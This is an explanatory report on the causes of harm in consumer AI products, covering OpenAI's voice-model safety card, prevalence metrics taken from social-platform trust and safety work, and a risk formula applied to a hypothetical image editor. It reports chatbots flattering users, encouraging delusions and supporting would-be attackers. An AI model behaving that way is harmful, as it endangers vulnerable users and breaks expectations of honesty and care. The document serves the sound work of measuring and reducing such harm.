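# Drivers of risk in consumer generative AI products: user misuse, model capability and product design

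## The three causes of harm in a consumer AI product

Consumer generative AI products are chatbots, image generators and voice assistants that the public uses directly, usually through an app or website. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. An OpenAI analysis from September 2025 found that 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work. With so many users, a harm that occurs in a tiny share of conversations can still affect many people, so developers need to know how often it happens and why.

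People use "ChatGPT" to mean several things. The model at its centre is a program that has learned from large amounts of text, images or sound to turn an input into an output. Around the model, the developer puts safeguards, which are any measures that lower harm, such as training the model to decline certain requests, filtering messages, building limits into the app and acting against abusive accounts. The product is what a person opens, and it includes the model, its safeguards, the interface, the memory of past chats, tools such as web search, and the rules on who may have an account.

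A safety test of the model alone may be a poor guide to the safety of the product. In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue that a model's risks can carry over to a product even when the conclusions of the model's safety tests do not. For example, adding a tool can create a new way for the product to fail, while an access rule can prevent a bad output from doing damage.

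Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two ChatGPT models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another AI model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudo-science. Half the conversations ran through the ChatGPT website and half through the API, which software developers use to send requests straight to a model. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation, harmful advice and encouragement of delusions over the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the website was somewhat worse than the API.

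The study is small, and its two human graders agreed only moderately. The researchers also had to rely on OpenAI's documentation for the assumption that the same model served both channels. Their results show that testing through the API can mislead in either direction, but not which layer of the product causes the difference.

### User behaviour, capability and design

Harm in a consumer AI product can come from what users do, what the model can do, and how the developer built the product. Most incidents involve more than one of these causes.

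User behaviour covers everything people bring to the product. Part of it is misuse, which means using the product to do something harmful that its rules forbid. For example, a person misuses a chatbot by asking it to write text messages posing as a bank to collect strangers' passwords.

Hazardous capability is what a model can do in a domain where help could cause serious harm, regardless of whether the product would allow it. For example, a chatbot that can find a flaw in a home router's software and write a working program to exploit it has a hazardous capability, even if it refuses every such request. A weaker model might comply but produce code that does not run.

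Product design is everything around the model that shapes how people use it, including the default settings. An image app might post every new picture to a public feed unless the user turns that off. A cruel picture of a classmate will then reach more people than it would on an app that keeps pictures private, even though the model and the request are the same.

This three-way split is an interpretation of what developers do and publish, not an official standard, and developers use other headings in their own documents. The boundaries between the categories are sometimes unclear. For example, a safeguard that developers train into the model changes how the model behaves, while a filter with much the same effect is part of the product.

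### Harm with no bad actor

Harm often occurs without a user who meant to cause it, so the word "misuse" can mislead. In 2025 a series of news reports described people whose long conversations with chatbots appeared to have fed delusions or self-harm. Some were hospitalised, and a few died by suicide. Kirgis and colleagues simulated users of this kind, who wanted someone to take their ideas seriously, and the harm came from the chatbot doing so too readily. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed three times as much of the harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. The simulated users followed the same script with both models, so the difference came from OpenAI's side.

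OpenAI treats users' distress as a separate problem. In an October 2025 addendum to the safety documentation for GPT-5, it said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT recognises distress and directs people to real-world support. It reported a 65 to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standard.

A user who trusts a chatbot too much can be harmed by acting on a false answer, such as a wrong figure for the safe dose of a medicine. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a test of short factual questions, the main GPT-5 model without web access answered 46% correctly and 47% incorrectly. ChatGPT has web browsing on by default, which lets the model look things up, so the amount of harm from over-trust depends partly on a product setting.

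Intent is also hard to read from a message. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix could come from a parent, a novelist or a poisoner. OpenAI gave this ambiguity as a reason for changing how it trains models. Earlier models were trained either to help or to refuse, depending on whether policy allowed the request, which worked poorly when the user's purpose was unclear. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond based on whether the answer itself would be safe, so it can explain something in general terms and leave out the detail that would help an attacker.

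Self-harm does not fit the usual categories well. A user who asks for a method wants something the model should withhold, but is also the person in danger. Closing the account is a sensible response to a scammer, but it could cut this user off from help the product might offer.

### What OpenAI tested in GPT-Live

All three causes appear in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published on 8 July. A system card is a developer's report on a model's or product's safety tests and safeguards at launch. This one covers two voice models, GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, which can listen and speak at the same time. They replaced the models behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice features, including dictation, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

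To test how the models respond to users, OpenAI took recordings from people who had chosen to share their voice chats, filtered out ineligible material and removed personal details as far as it could. It then transcribed the audio, generated the new model's response and graded that response for safety. For a second test, the company generated prompts from its own safety policies, aiming at rare and borderline cases, and converted them into synthetic speech.

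The table gives some of the larger model's scores. Higher scores are safer, and the maximum is 1.00. "Emotional reliance" concerns users who come to depend on the chatbot emotionally.

| Category | Real recordings: Advanced Voice Mode | Real recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
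| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Illicit behaviour is the category closest to misuse, and the new model improved on it a great deal in both tests. The other three categories mostly concern users with no bad intent, and their results are mixed. On real recordings, the mental health score did not change and the emotional reliance score fell, while both improved on synthetic speech. OpenAI notes that the fall in the emotional reliance score is not statistically significant. It says the results may differ between the two tests because real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing the model towards unsafe answers.

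The comparison probably overstates how much safer the new models are. OpenAI built the test from real recordings, focusing on cases that the old models had not handled well. A new model that was no safer overall but failed on different cases would still tend to score higher. The old models were also dated. Willison's blog post *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) traces the previous voice mode to the era of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Because the comparison favors the new models, even a statistically uncertain fall in emotional reliance deserves attention.

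OpenAI warns that the scores are "not prevalence weighted". Prevalence, a measure that AI developers adopted from social platforms, is the share of all conversations, messages or users affected by a given harm. The 0.82 for emotional reliance means that the model fell short on about 18% of a set of deliberately hard cases. It is not a failure rate for all voice chats, or even for emotional ones.

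Estimating a failure rate in real use from the score in the table requires knowing how common such cases are. Suppose, hypothetically, that they make up one in 1,000 conversations. Failures of this kind would then occur in 18 of every 100,000 conversations. If such cases made up one in 100 conversations, the number of failures would rise to 180 per 100,000, but the score in the table would be the same.

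OpenAI has published measurements from real use for other models. It tested GPT-5 for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too much, on a fixed set of messages and on a random sample of live responses. The score on the fixed set fell by about 64% compared with GPT-4o. In live use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI describes its fixed tests as closer to a "worst case" and its live measurements as a way to see how common a problem is and catch shifts in how people behave. The GPT-Live card contains only worst-case results.

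### What the voice model can do alone

OpenAI judged hazardous capability separately under its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither voice model could plausibly rate as High in biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI ran no tests for self-improvement because the voice models are less capable than its text model GPT-5.5 Thinking. That seems reasonable, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated one day later, places even the next family of models below High in that category.

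The group's conclusion applies only to the voice models "when operating without delegation". In the product, GPT-Live passes requests that need a web search or careful reasoning to a stronger text model and reads out the result. At launch that model was GPT-5.5, and OpenAI promised to keep swapping in newer ones. The company rates the GPT-5.6 family as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. A caller can therefore reach far more capability than the voice model has by itself, and that capability can grow without any change to the voice model.

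OpenAI responds that delegated work is covered by the safeguards of whichever model does it. This is plausible, but the card gives little evidence for it on the most serious risks. OpenAI tested for unsafe responses with delegation switched on, but the results tables have no category for biological or cyber risk. The card also doesn't report whether the text model's safeguards work equally well when a request comes through the voice model.

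### What the product adds and takes away

Some of the protection comes from features OpenAI left out of the voice models, which cannot run code and have little access to tools except through the models they delegate to. OpenAI cites these limits as a reason the voice models' own cybersecurity risk is low, and says it will reassess that risk before adding tools.

Other protections exist because the product speaks. A text product can check a finished answer before showing it, but a user listening to a spoken answer may already have heard half the sentence. GPT-Live's safeguards therefore check both sides of the conversation as it happens. They can steer the model towards a safer answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show support resources on the screen or end the call. The card doesn't report how often these checks catch a harmful answer or cut off a harmless call. The testers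 OpenAI asked to attack the system did so with these outer safeguards switched off, so their findings concern the model's training and are little evidence of how well the checks work.

An AI's voice can add risk. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o's voice in 2024, it warned that realistic speech made people more likely to treat the AI as human. Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users ‘emotionally attached’* quoted the company as saying that some early testers had used language that might indicate they were "forming connections with the model". GPT-Live goes further by saying "mhmm" while the user talks and staying quiet when the user needs time to think. These features make it pleasant to use, but they may also make it easier to depend on.

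Emotional reliance is therefore hard to assign to one cause. A lonely user, a model that answers warmly and a voice that sounds attentive may all contribute. The Preparedness Framework does not help here because none of its three categories covers conversational ability. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rated persuasion as a medium risk, but the list of categories OpenAI applied to GPT-Live no longer includes it. The company has instead started longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance among GPT-Live's users.

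By default, paying users get GPT-Live-1 and free users get the mini version, which scored lower on real recordings for mental health (0.84 against 0.90) and self-harm (0.92 against 0.96). Some of that gap may be noise, but any real difference affects people who did not choose the smaller model. Live's user base will also change on 11 December 2026, when OpenAI moves everyone still using the older voice modes to it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026).

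The product's July card is already out of date in one respect. In September the company opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers, who can pair it with the newer GPT-6 Astra or with another company's model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). If they use another company's model, the work delegated to it is covered only by the safeguards that company and the developer have put in place, not by OpenAI's.

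## What trust and safety work on social platforms passed on

AI companies took the concept of prevalence from trust and safety, the profession that writes online platforms' rules on abuse, looks for violations and acts against them. *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, by Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, defines the field as the study of how people abuse the internet to cause real harm, "often using products the way they are designed to work". Someone who sends a threat through a messaging app is using the app to deliver a message, as it was designed to do. A scammer who asks a chatbot for a polite email about an unpaid invoice is also using the product normally. AI companies therefore face a kind of problem that platforms have worked on for more than two decades.

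### How the profession arose

On the early web, site owners and administrators moderated as they saw fit, deleting comments or blocking troublemakers. Almost no technology company had a dedicated trust and safety team before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history by the Trust & Safety Professional Association.

The online marketplace eBay was one of the first companies to use the term "trust and safety". In 1999 it announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which gave users easy access to customer support and to escrow, where a third party holds the buyer's money until the sale is complete. In 2002, eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a team that looked for fraud before any money changed hands.

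Social media made the work much larger. The law professor Danielle Citron, who advised several of the companies, described the early years in Jackson's podcast *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (2025). In 2009 two people at Twitter handled abuse, and the company's public rules were a few words long. Facebook wrote more detailed definitions of hate speech but kept them internal until someone leaked them in 2011. US law put little pressure on either company, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In Citron's account, the companies began spending substantial money on this work only around 2014, after harassment campaigns against women in gaming and the posting of celebrities' nude photos alarmed advertisers.

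Trust and safety work expanded again in response to political manipulation. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, said on the same podcast that a Russian operation had used Facebook's Pages product to reach more than 100 million Americans. Facebook then told every product team to set up its own "integrity" team to look for ways its product could do harm.

By the mid-2010s, the largest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors working on trust and safety, according to Citron and Waldman (2026) in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*. Shulruff and Menking (2026) point out in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* that most people in the profession are not content moderators. The profession also includes investigators, engineers, lawyers and policy writers.

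Trust and safety teams have since shrunk at many platforms. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes rolling layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft, and Citron and Waldman argue that much of the remaining work has shifted towards compliance paperwork. Some specialists took their experience to AI companies. Dave Willner, for example, has led trust and safety teams at Facebook, Airbnb and OpenAI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Automating Content Policy*.

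### Rules, detection and penalties

A large platform needs written policies because thousands of reviewers have to reach the same decision about the same post. Citron recalls companies working out how bullying differs from stalking, and what counts as a threat. AI developers need similar documents for their graders, the people or models that label a chatbot's outputs as acceptable or not.

Platforms find violations through user reports and automated detection. One automated method is hash matching, in which software computes a short code from a known illegal image and looks for uploads with a matching code. It works well when the same material is uploaded repeatedly. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that several hundred thousand images historically made up most of the child sexual abuse imagery in circulation.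 For new material, platforms use classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule.

Both reviewers and classifiers make mistakes, so platforms let users appeal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put enforcement precision on Facebook at about 91% in the first half of the year, which implies that roughly one action in 11 was wrong. Meta has also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted in a quarter. The second figure sounds far better mainly because its denominator includes all the posts Meta left alone. AI developers face the same choice of denominator when they report how often a safeguard blocks a harmless request.

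Penalties have also become more varied. Platforms can put a warning screen over a post, label it, show it to fewer people, block a feature or suspend the account. One reason to start with a mild penalty is that many people break rules by accident. In a survey described in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), nearly half of respondents said they didn't know the rule they had broken.

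### Actors, behaviour and content

Sometimes the clearest evidence of abuse lies outside the post itself. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) divides online disinformation into three parts, now often called the ABC framework. "Actors" are people who knowingly run a deceptive campaign and hide who they are. "Behaviour" covers the techniques that make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts or paid engagement. "Content" is what the posts contain, such as false medical advice or a doctored video.

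The division matters because each part calls for different evidence and expertise. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines. The company said it based the decision on the use of fake accounts and coordination among the people behind them, not on what they had posted. Later analysis found hate speech and manipulated photos of politicians among the posts, but Facebook did not need to judge those posts to stop the campaign.

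Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation* says that the ABC framework has shaped how many of the biggest technology companies handle disinformation, and mentions a proposal to add a "D" for distribution. The addition would address a gap, since a platform's recommendations can spread a deceptive post much further than its author could. François had already raised this concern under "behaviour".

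The framework's actor and behaviour categories still describe a chatbot's user, covering who is asking and whether they are running 50 accounts at once. Content is harder to attribute to one party because the user supplies the request and the company's model writes the answer. The framework also has no category for hazardous capability. Social platforms needed one less because they mostly carried material that people had made elsewhere.

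### Designing for safety

Citron says her early discussions with platforms were about policy and how to respond after abuse had happened, and that discussions about product design came later. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began developing principles for product design in 2018 and describes them in *Safety by Design*. The regulator asks companies to assess how people could misuse a feature before releasing it, make the most protective privacy and safety settings the default, and publish data on whether their safety features work. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, compares the idea to fitting seatbelts in cars.

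Social platforms have tried adding steps to sign-up and warning users before they post something potentially abusive. These measures carry over easily to AI products because they are part of the product's design and do not depend on who writes the content. An image app that keeps new pictures private by default applies the same principle.

Safety by design is weakest where it relies on prediction. Howell (2026), in *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World?*, questions whether companies can be expected to anticipate and eliminate harms before they occur. Seatbelt designers know a good deal about crashes, but the designers of a new chatbot feature may have no record of how people abuse it. A careful review before launch is still worth doing, but the company also needs a way to find the harms that the review missed.

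### Counting what people saw

For years platforms mainly reported how much content they had removed, which is hard to interpret. If removals double, the platform may have become better at finding abuse, or the amount of abuse may have doubled.

The "proactive rate" has a similar flaw. It is the share of the violating posts a company acted on that it found before any user reported them. Facebook (2021) said this rate had passed 97% for hate speech, but acknowledged that it does not show what the company is missing. The rate leaves out posts that no user reports and no classifier catches. Facebook therefore called prevalence its most important metric.

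Meta's *Prevalence* gives the definition:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated total views of content

If the prevalence of nudity is 0.20%, then 20 of every 10,000 views were of posts that broke the nudity rules. Meta estimates this in three steps:

1. It draws a sample of views from across most of Facebook or Instagram. A post that people saw a million times is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post seen once.
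2. Reviewers label the post in each sampled view as violating or not. Meta may have two people check it, with a third to settle disagreements.
3. It calculates the violating share and reports a range that reflects the uncertainty of sampling, such as 0.18% to 0.20%.

When violations are very rare, the sample may contain too few cases to support an estimate, so Meta gives only an upper limit. A limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda would mean the company is confident that such posts account for no more than four in every 10,000 views.

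The method captures abuse regardless of how it got past moderation. Facebook (2019) listed four ways this happens: the company finds a post after people have seen it, takes too long to review it, reviews it and makes the wrong decision, or never finds it. A measure of removal speed misses posts that were wrongly judged or never found.

YouTube uses nearly the same measure under another name. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reported that 0.16 to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020 were of videos that broke YouTube's rules, down by more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017. The company said it prefers this measure to removal time because a video that stays up for more than a day but gets 100 views probably does less damage than one that reaches thousands of people in a few hours.

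When violations are rare, a simple random sample must be large to measure their rate precisely. At a rate of 0.2%, a sample of 4,000 views would contain about eight violating ones, but could contain five or 12 by chance. YouTube uses a classifier to sort videos into groups by risk and samples more heavily from the riskier groups. It then weights the results so that each group counts in proportion to its share of all views. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, judged this approach statistically sound and put the margin of error for a whole quarter at about 0.01 percentage points. Google paid for the assessment, and Barnett did not check the reviewers' labels or have access to the underlying data.

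Changes in prevalence can be hard to explain even when the margin of error is small. The table shows changes Meta reported for late 2025 and the first half of 2026, some of them in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Platform and category | Before | After | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
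| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Instagram, nudity and sexual activity | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | Changes to reviewers' training and workflow affected the labels |

Only the first change reflects better enforcement. The Instagram figure rose because reviewers labelled the samples differently, so it is weak evidence that users saw more nudity. Changing the rules can have a similar effect. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 after it tightened its policy on online gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

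Prevalence also leaves out severity, because every violating view counts the same. In *Hard Questions*, Schultz (2018), then Facebook's head of analytics, wrote that a post's total impact is its number of views multiplied by the harm done per view. He conceded that the company could not measure harm per view, since there is no agreed way to compare terrorist propaganda with images of child abuse. Facebook instead ranked types of harm by priority, so it would deal with a naked photo posted by a vengeful former partner before an ordinary breach of its nudity rules.

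*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that samples views every day and labels them with a language model that has been checked against examples with known answers. Meta has also begun to use AI in its prevalence estimates. Using AI makes frequent measurement much cheaper, and AI companies can use the same approach on their own products.

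### What changes with a chatbot

OpenAI's job advertisements show that it wants to carry this work over. Its advertisement for a *Data Scientist, Safety* includes "build prevalence estimators" among the duties and lists trust and safety first among helpful backgrounds. The *Product Manager, Safety Measurement* would direct how the company measures harm in real use and represent its "topline safety metric". The advertisements do not show how good OpenAI's estimates are, because they only describe work the company wants done. The data scientist advertisement also describes problems with "no existing playbooks", which seems accurate because several assumptions behind the platforms' methods do not hold for a chatbot.

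The most basic difference is that a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model, whereas Facebook moderates posts its users write. This weakens a chatbot company's claim to be only a host. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, discusses the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment shielded the chatbot's responses. The case settled in early 2026, which left the wider question of liability open.

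An AI company also has more control over content than a social platform does, because its own model writes it. OpenAI can retrain a model that flatters people too much and so change its answers to everyone, while Facebook has no comparable way to change what its users write.

Detection is harder when every image or message can be new. Kelley and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, discussed this with 43 trust and safety experts in workshops between March 2024 and January 2025. Each six-hour workshop covered one subject: child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams or violent extremism.

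The experts expected AI to help both attackers and defenders, but the balance differed by subject. Child safety experts expected the most disruption, because offenders can generate unlimited new images while hash matching recognises only images already on a list. Scam experts expected an existing arms race to speed up as both sides adopt AI. Election experts thought the effect might be modest, since false and misleading material was already overwhelming them. Kelley and colleagues conclude that a method that works in one of these areas may fail in another, which is a problem for companies that use one set of procedures for all their safety work.

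The study is limited because it had only one group per subject, the participants met in Google's offices, and AI has improved a great deal since. Much of the discussion was about AI-generated material appearing on platforms, which is a different problem from running a chatbot. But one expert on extremism described chatbots that were built to be supportive and ended up encouraging users who said they wanted to carry out an attack.

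A private conversation like that lacks many of the signals that platforms rely on. According to Forum AI's essay, a misinformation classifier could almost ignore what a post said and track how quickly, and in what pattern, people reshared it. A one-to-one chat has no resharing to track. AI companies can still look for suspicious patterns across accounts, as the essay notes, but they depend much more on the text itself.

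User reports are likely to be less useful for chatbots than for social platforms. On a platform, the target of harassment or a bystander can report a post, but only the user sees a chatbot conversation. A scammer has no reason to report a chatbot for helping to write a scam, and a user with a delusion may be pleased with the chatbot's answers.

The platforms' own figures are of little use here because Meta's best-known safety metric, prevalence, leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. Those conversations are the closest thing on a social platform to a chat with an AI.

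Removing content also matters less for AI companies than for social platforms. Deleting an answer does little once the user has read it, so the company has to act before or while the model responds. Some AI products do host content that can be taken down, such as an image app with a public feed, where the company can count views and remove pictures much as Instagram does.

Developers need a measure other than views for private chats. Meta already uses one for fake accounts, which it reports as a share of active accounts because it assumes fake accounts do harm even if nobody sees them. An AI company could count messages, conversations or users, and the choice can greatly change the result.

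Suppose 1,000 people each have 10 conversations with a chatbot, and each conversation contains 10 replies. Ten of these people each have one conversation in which five replies encourage a delusion. The prevalence is then 0.05% measured by reply, 0.1% by conversation and 1% by user.

All three figures are correct, but they suit different harms. Counting replies makes sense when a single reply can hurt someone, for example by giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Counting users is better for harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional reliance, which a grader might not recognise in any one reply.

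None of these units measures what happens after the text leaves the product. If a scammer copies one message from a chatbot and sends it to 10,000 phones, the AI company sees a single bad reply, whereas a social platform that showed the same message to 10,000 people would count 10,000 views.

### The dispute over keep or remove

Forum AI's essay argues that platforms spent 15 years on the wrong question, whether each post should stay up or come down, and that every decision led to a dispute about censorship. A generated answer does not exist until the model writes it, so the developer can ask what it should contain. The essay recommends judging answers by whether qualified experts would find them reasonable in context, and putting most of the effort into training the model, with filters as a last resort.

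This is persuasive for many ordinary conversations. If a user asks about stopping an antidepressant, several answers might comply with the rules, but a doctor would find some much more helpful than others. A test that only checks whether an answer is allowed would not detect that difference.

But the essay exaggerates how crude the old approach was. By its own account, platforms applied different standards to hosting a post and recommending it, and had long labeled posts or reduced their visibility as well as removing them. Forum AI has a commercial interest in the method it recommends, because it evaluates models against criteria written by experts.

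Severe abuse is the main reason to keep firm rules. Sexual images of children are never acceptable, so no expert needs to judge which to allow, and the essay itself accepts that rules are "necessary starting points". A person whose request for such images is refused can reword it and try again, so the company may also need to act against the account. In another job advertisement, *Protection Scientist Engineer, Integrity*, OpenAI describes a team that handles child safety, violence and misuse by governments, and asks applicants to connect detection with policy, review and enforcement. For self-harm, the advertisement calls for more careful judgement, including distinguishing harmful conversations from supportive ones and from requests for help.

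Broad rules also have drawbacks. Kelley and colleagues give the example of a model designed to avoid every topic related to children, which would block abusers but also the child safety experts trying to stop them.

To estimate prevalence, even a company that prefers expert judgement needs its graders to decide which sampled answers were bad enough to count. Instagram's nudity figures rose by roughly half when Meta changed how its reviewers worked, and a chatbot's figures could change just as much if graders revised their view of what counts as a reasonable answer.

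## Defining the harm and writing the risk as a product of factors

Before estimating a product's risk, a developer has to decide exactly what to count. "Abuse of the image editor" is too vague, because two analysts could reach different totals from the same week of data. A usable definition specifies the harmful event, the unit for counting it and the denominator. For an image editor, the event might be an edit that shows a real person naked without their consent. The unit could be an image, a person depicted or a view, and the denominator could be all edits users make in a week.

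The definition also needs a baseline. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards agency's guidance on generative AI, notes that harm presumes a starting situation that the AI makes worse. Scammers wrote phishing emails long before chatbots existed, so a chatbot's contribution is the extra fraud it makes possible, not all the fraud committed with one.

If a product can take actions, the event should be defined as what actually happened, which may differ from what the AI reported. Palia and colleagues give the example of a customer-support assistant that says it has issued a refund. The developer has to check the account records to know whether the money moved and whether the customer was entitled to it.

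Past incidents can help a developer decide which harms to define. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 recorded AI incidents and suggests the most relevant ones. The researchers first described each product by eight features, such as its intended users and type of output. After 21 people had tried the tool, they added 13 more features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. An AI model made most of the relevance judgments, so the results are weak evidence that the tool finds the right harms.

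### The formula

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. For a product that people use millions of times a week, it helps to split the likelihood into parts:

expected harm = number of uses × share of requests that are harmful × pass-through rate × harm per output

The pass-through rate is the share of harmful requests that still receive the harmful output after all safeguards. Harm per output is measured in the unit used in the definition of harm, such as views, money lost or injuries.

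A product with several kinds of harmful request needs a separate calculation for each kind. In symbols, the total is:

H = N × (s₁p₁h₁ + s₂p₂h₂ + …)

Here N is the number of uses. For each kind of request, s is the share, p is the pass-through rate and h is the harm per output. The sum only makes sense if every h is in the same unit. A developer that can't compare the severity of different harms, as Facebook could not, should report separate totals.

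The formula also works for harm with no bad actor. The second factor is then the share of requests, such as questions about medicine doses, where a bad answer could hurt someone. The third is the share of those requests that get a bad answer.

Users, the model and the product's design can each affect every factor:

| Factor | Users | Model | Product design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | How many people come, and how often | Better results attract more use | Price, sign-up rules, placement in a popular app |
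| Share of harmful requests | Intentions, distress, curiosity | New abilities make new requests worth trying | Buttons, suggested prompts, age limits |
| Pass-through rate | Rewording and repeated attempts | Training to refuse, and whether the output works | Filters, usage limits, account bans |
| Harm per output | What people do with the output | Realism, accuracy, usefulness to an attacker | Default audience, sharing tools, warnings |

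Developers have not agreed on a formula for product risk, and this one is a simplification. Its main use is to show what a developer would have to measure and which of those measurements a model test leaves out.

### A hypothetical image editor

Suppose an image editor handles 10 million edits a week. In 0.2% of them, or 20,000, the user asks for a sexual image of a real person who has not agreed to it. The safeguards stop 95% of these requests, so the pass-through rate is 5% and the editor produces 1,000 harmful images a week. Images are private by default, and on average two people see each harmful one.

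The company then adds a button that changes the clothes of anyone in a photo with one click. Users no longer have to think of the request or put it into words, and the harmful share rises to 1%. Later the company starts posting every edit to a public feed by default, and the average number of viewers per harmful image rises to 50.

| | Original editor | Button added | Button and public posting |
|---|---|---|---|
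| Edits per week | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Harmful requests | 20,000 (0.2%) | 100,000 (1%) | 100,000 (1%) |
| Pass-through rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful images | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Average viewers per harmful image | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Exposures | 2,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |

Exposures have risen by a factor of 125, although the model is the same. A test that sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests would give the same score before and after. To cancel the increase with better safeguards alone, the company would have to cut the pass-through rate from 5% to 0.04%. Making posts private again would immediately remove most of the increase.

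Dividing the increase between the two changes is harder because the split depends on their order. The button came first and added 8,000 exposures, and public posting then added 240,000. If the company had made the changes in the opposite order, public posting would have added 48,000 and the button 200,000. In either order, the button multiplies exposures by five and public posting multiplies them by 25, so reporting the effects as multipliers is clearer.

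The size of the increase also depends on whether the company counts images or exposures. One reason to count images is that a person who appears in such an image may suffer whether two people see it or 50. But if the company counts only images, the increase is fivefold and public posting seems to have done no damage. Counting both would avoid that mistake.

Averages can mislead too. A mean of 50 viewers per image could describe 5,000 images with about 50 viewers each, or 5,000 images of which one reached 100,000 people and accounted for 40% of all exposures. The second case calls for a way to stop a single image from spreading, but you could not tell this from the average alone.

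### When one factor changes another

The example assumes that each product change affects only one factor, but real changes often affect several. A one-click button could attract people who had never used the editor, which would raise the number of edits as well as the harmful share. A more realistic model could do the same, because some people who would not bother with a crude fake would want a convincing one. A public feed gives harmful images a larger audience and also shows other users what the editor can do, so some of them may make similar ones.

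The button could change the pass-through rate as well. If the safeguards work partly by scanning what users type, they have less text to check when a user only clicks. If the 80,000 extra harmful requests got through at a rate of 10% instead of 5%, the editor would produce 9,000 harmful images a week rather than 5,000. The button could also lower the rate, since a developer can switch off a button for photos of real people more easily than it can anticipate every typed request.

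Repeated attempts can also turn a pass-through rate that looks low per request into a high rate per person. Suppose 2,000 people made the original 20,000 harmful requests, with ten attempts each. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, about 40% of these people would get at least one harmful image (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real attempts would not be independent, because people learn from refusals and some requests never work. Palia and colleagues similarly note that in tests by simulated attackers, the failure rate depends on the attacker's skill and how many tries the test allows.

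A fall in the prevalence of harmful requests can also be misleading, because the number of harmful images may not have changed. If the editor becomes popular for holiday photos and weekly edits double to 20 million, the same 20,000 harmful requests make up 0.1% of edits instead of 0.2%.

For these reasons, a developer can't safely predict the effect of a change by altering one number and leaving the rest alone. The formula describes a period the developer has already measured more reliably than it forecasts what a new feature will do.

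### How published frameworks divide the causes

Regulators and researchers have divided the causes of harm in several other ways. An early proposal from Google DeepMind, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), sets out three layers of testing. The capability layer covers what the system produces, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment.

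Their example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a system gets facts wrong, but whether anyone is deceived depends on who is using it and whether the app labels AI-generated material. Damage to public trust depends partly on whether reliable fact-checkers exist. They concluded that capability tests are necessary but can't establish safety on their own. Most of the tests they surveyed, which were those available in October 2023, measured capability, and 75% covered only text.

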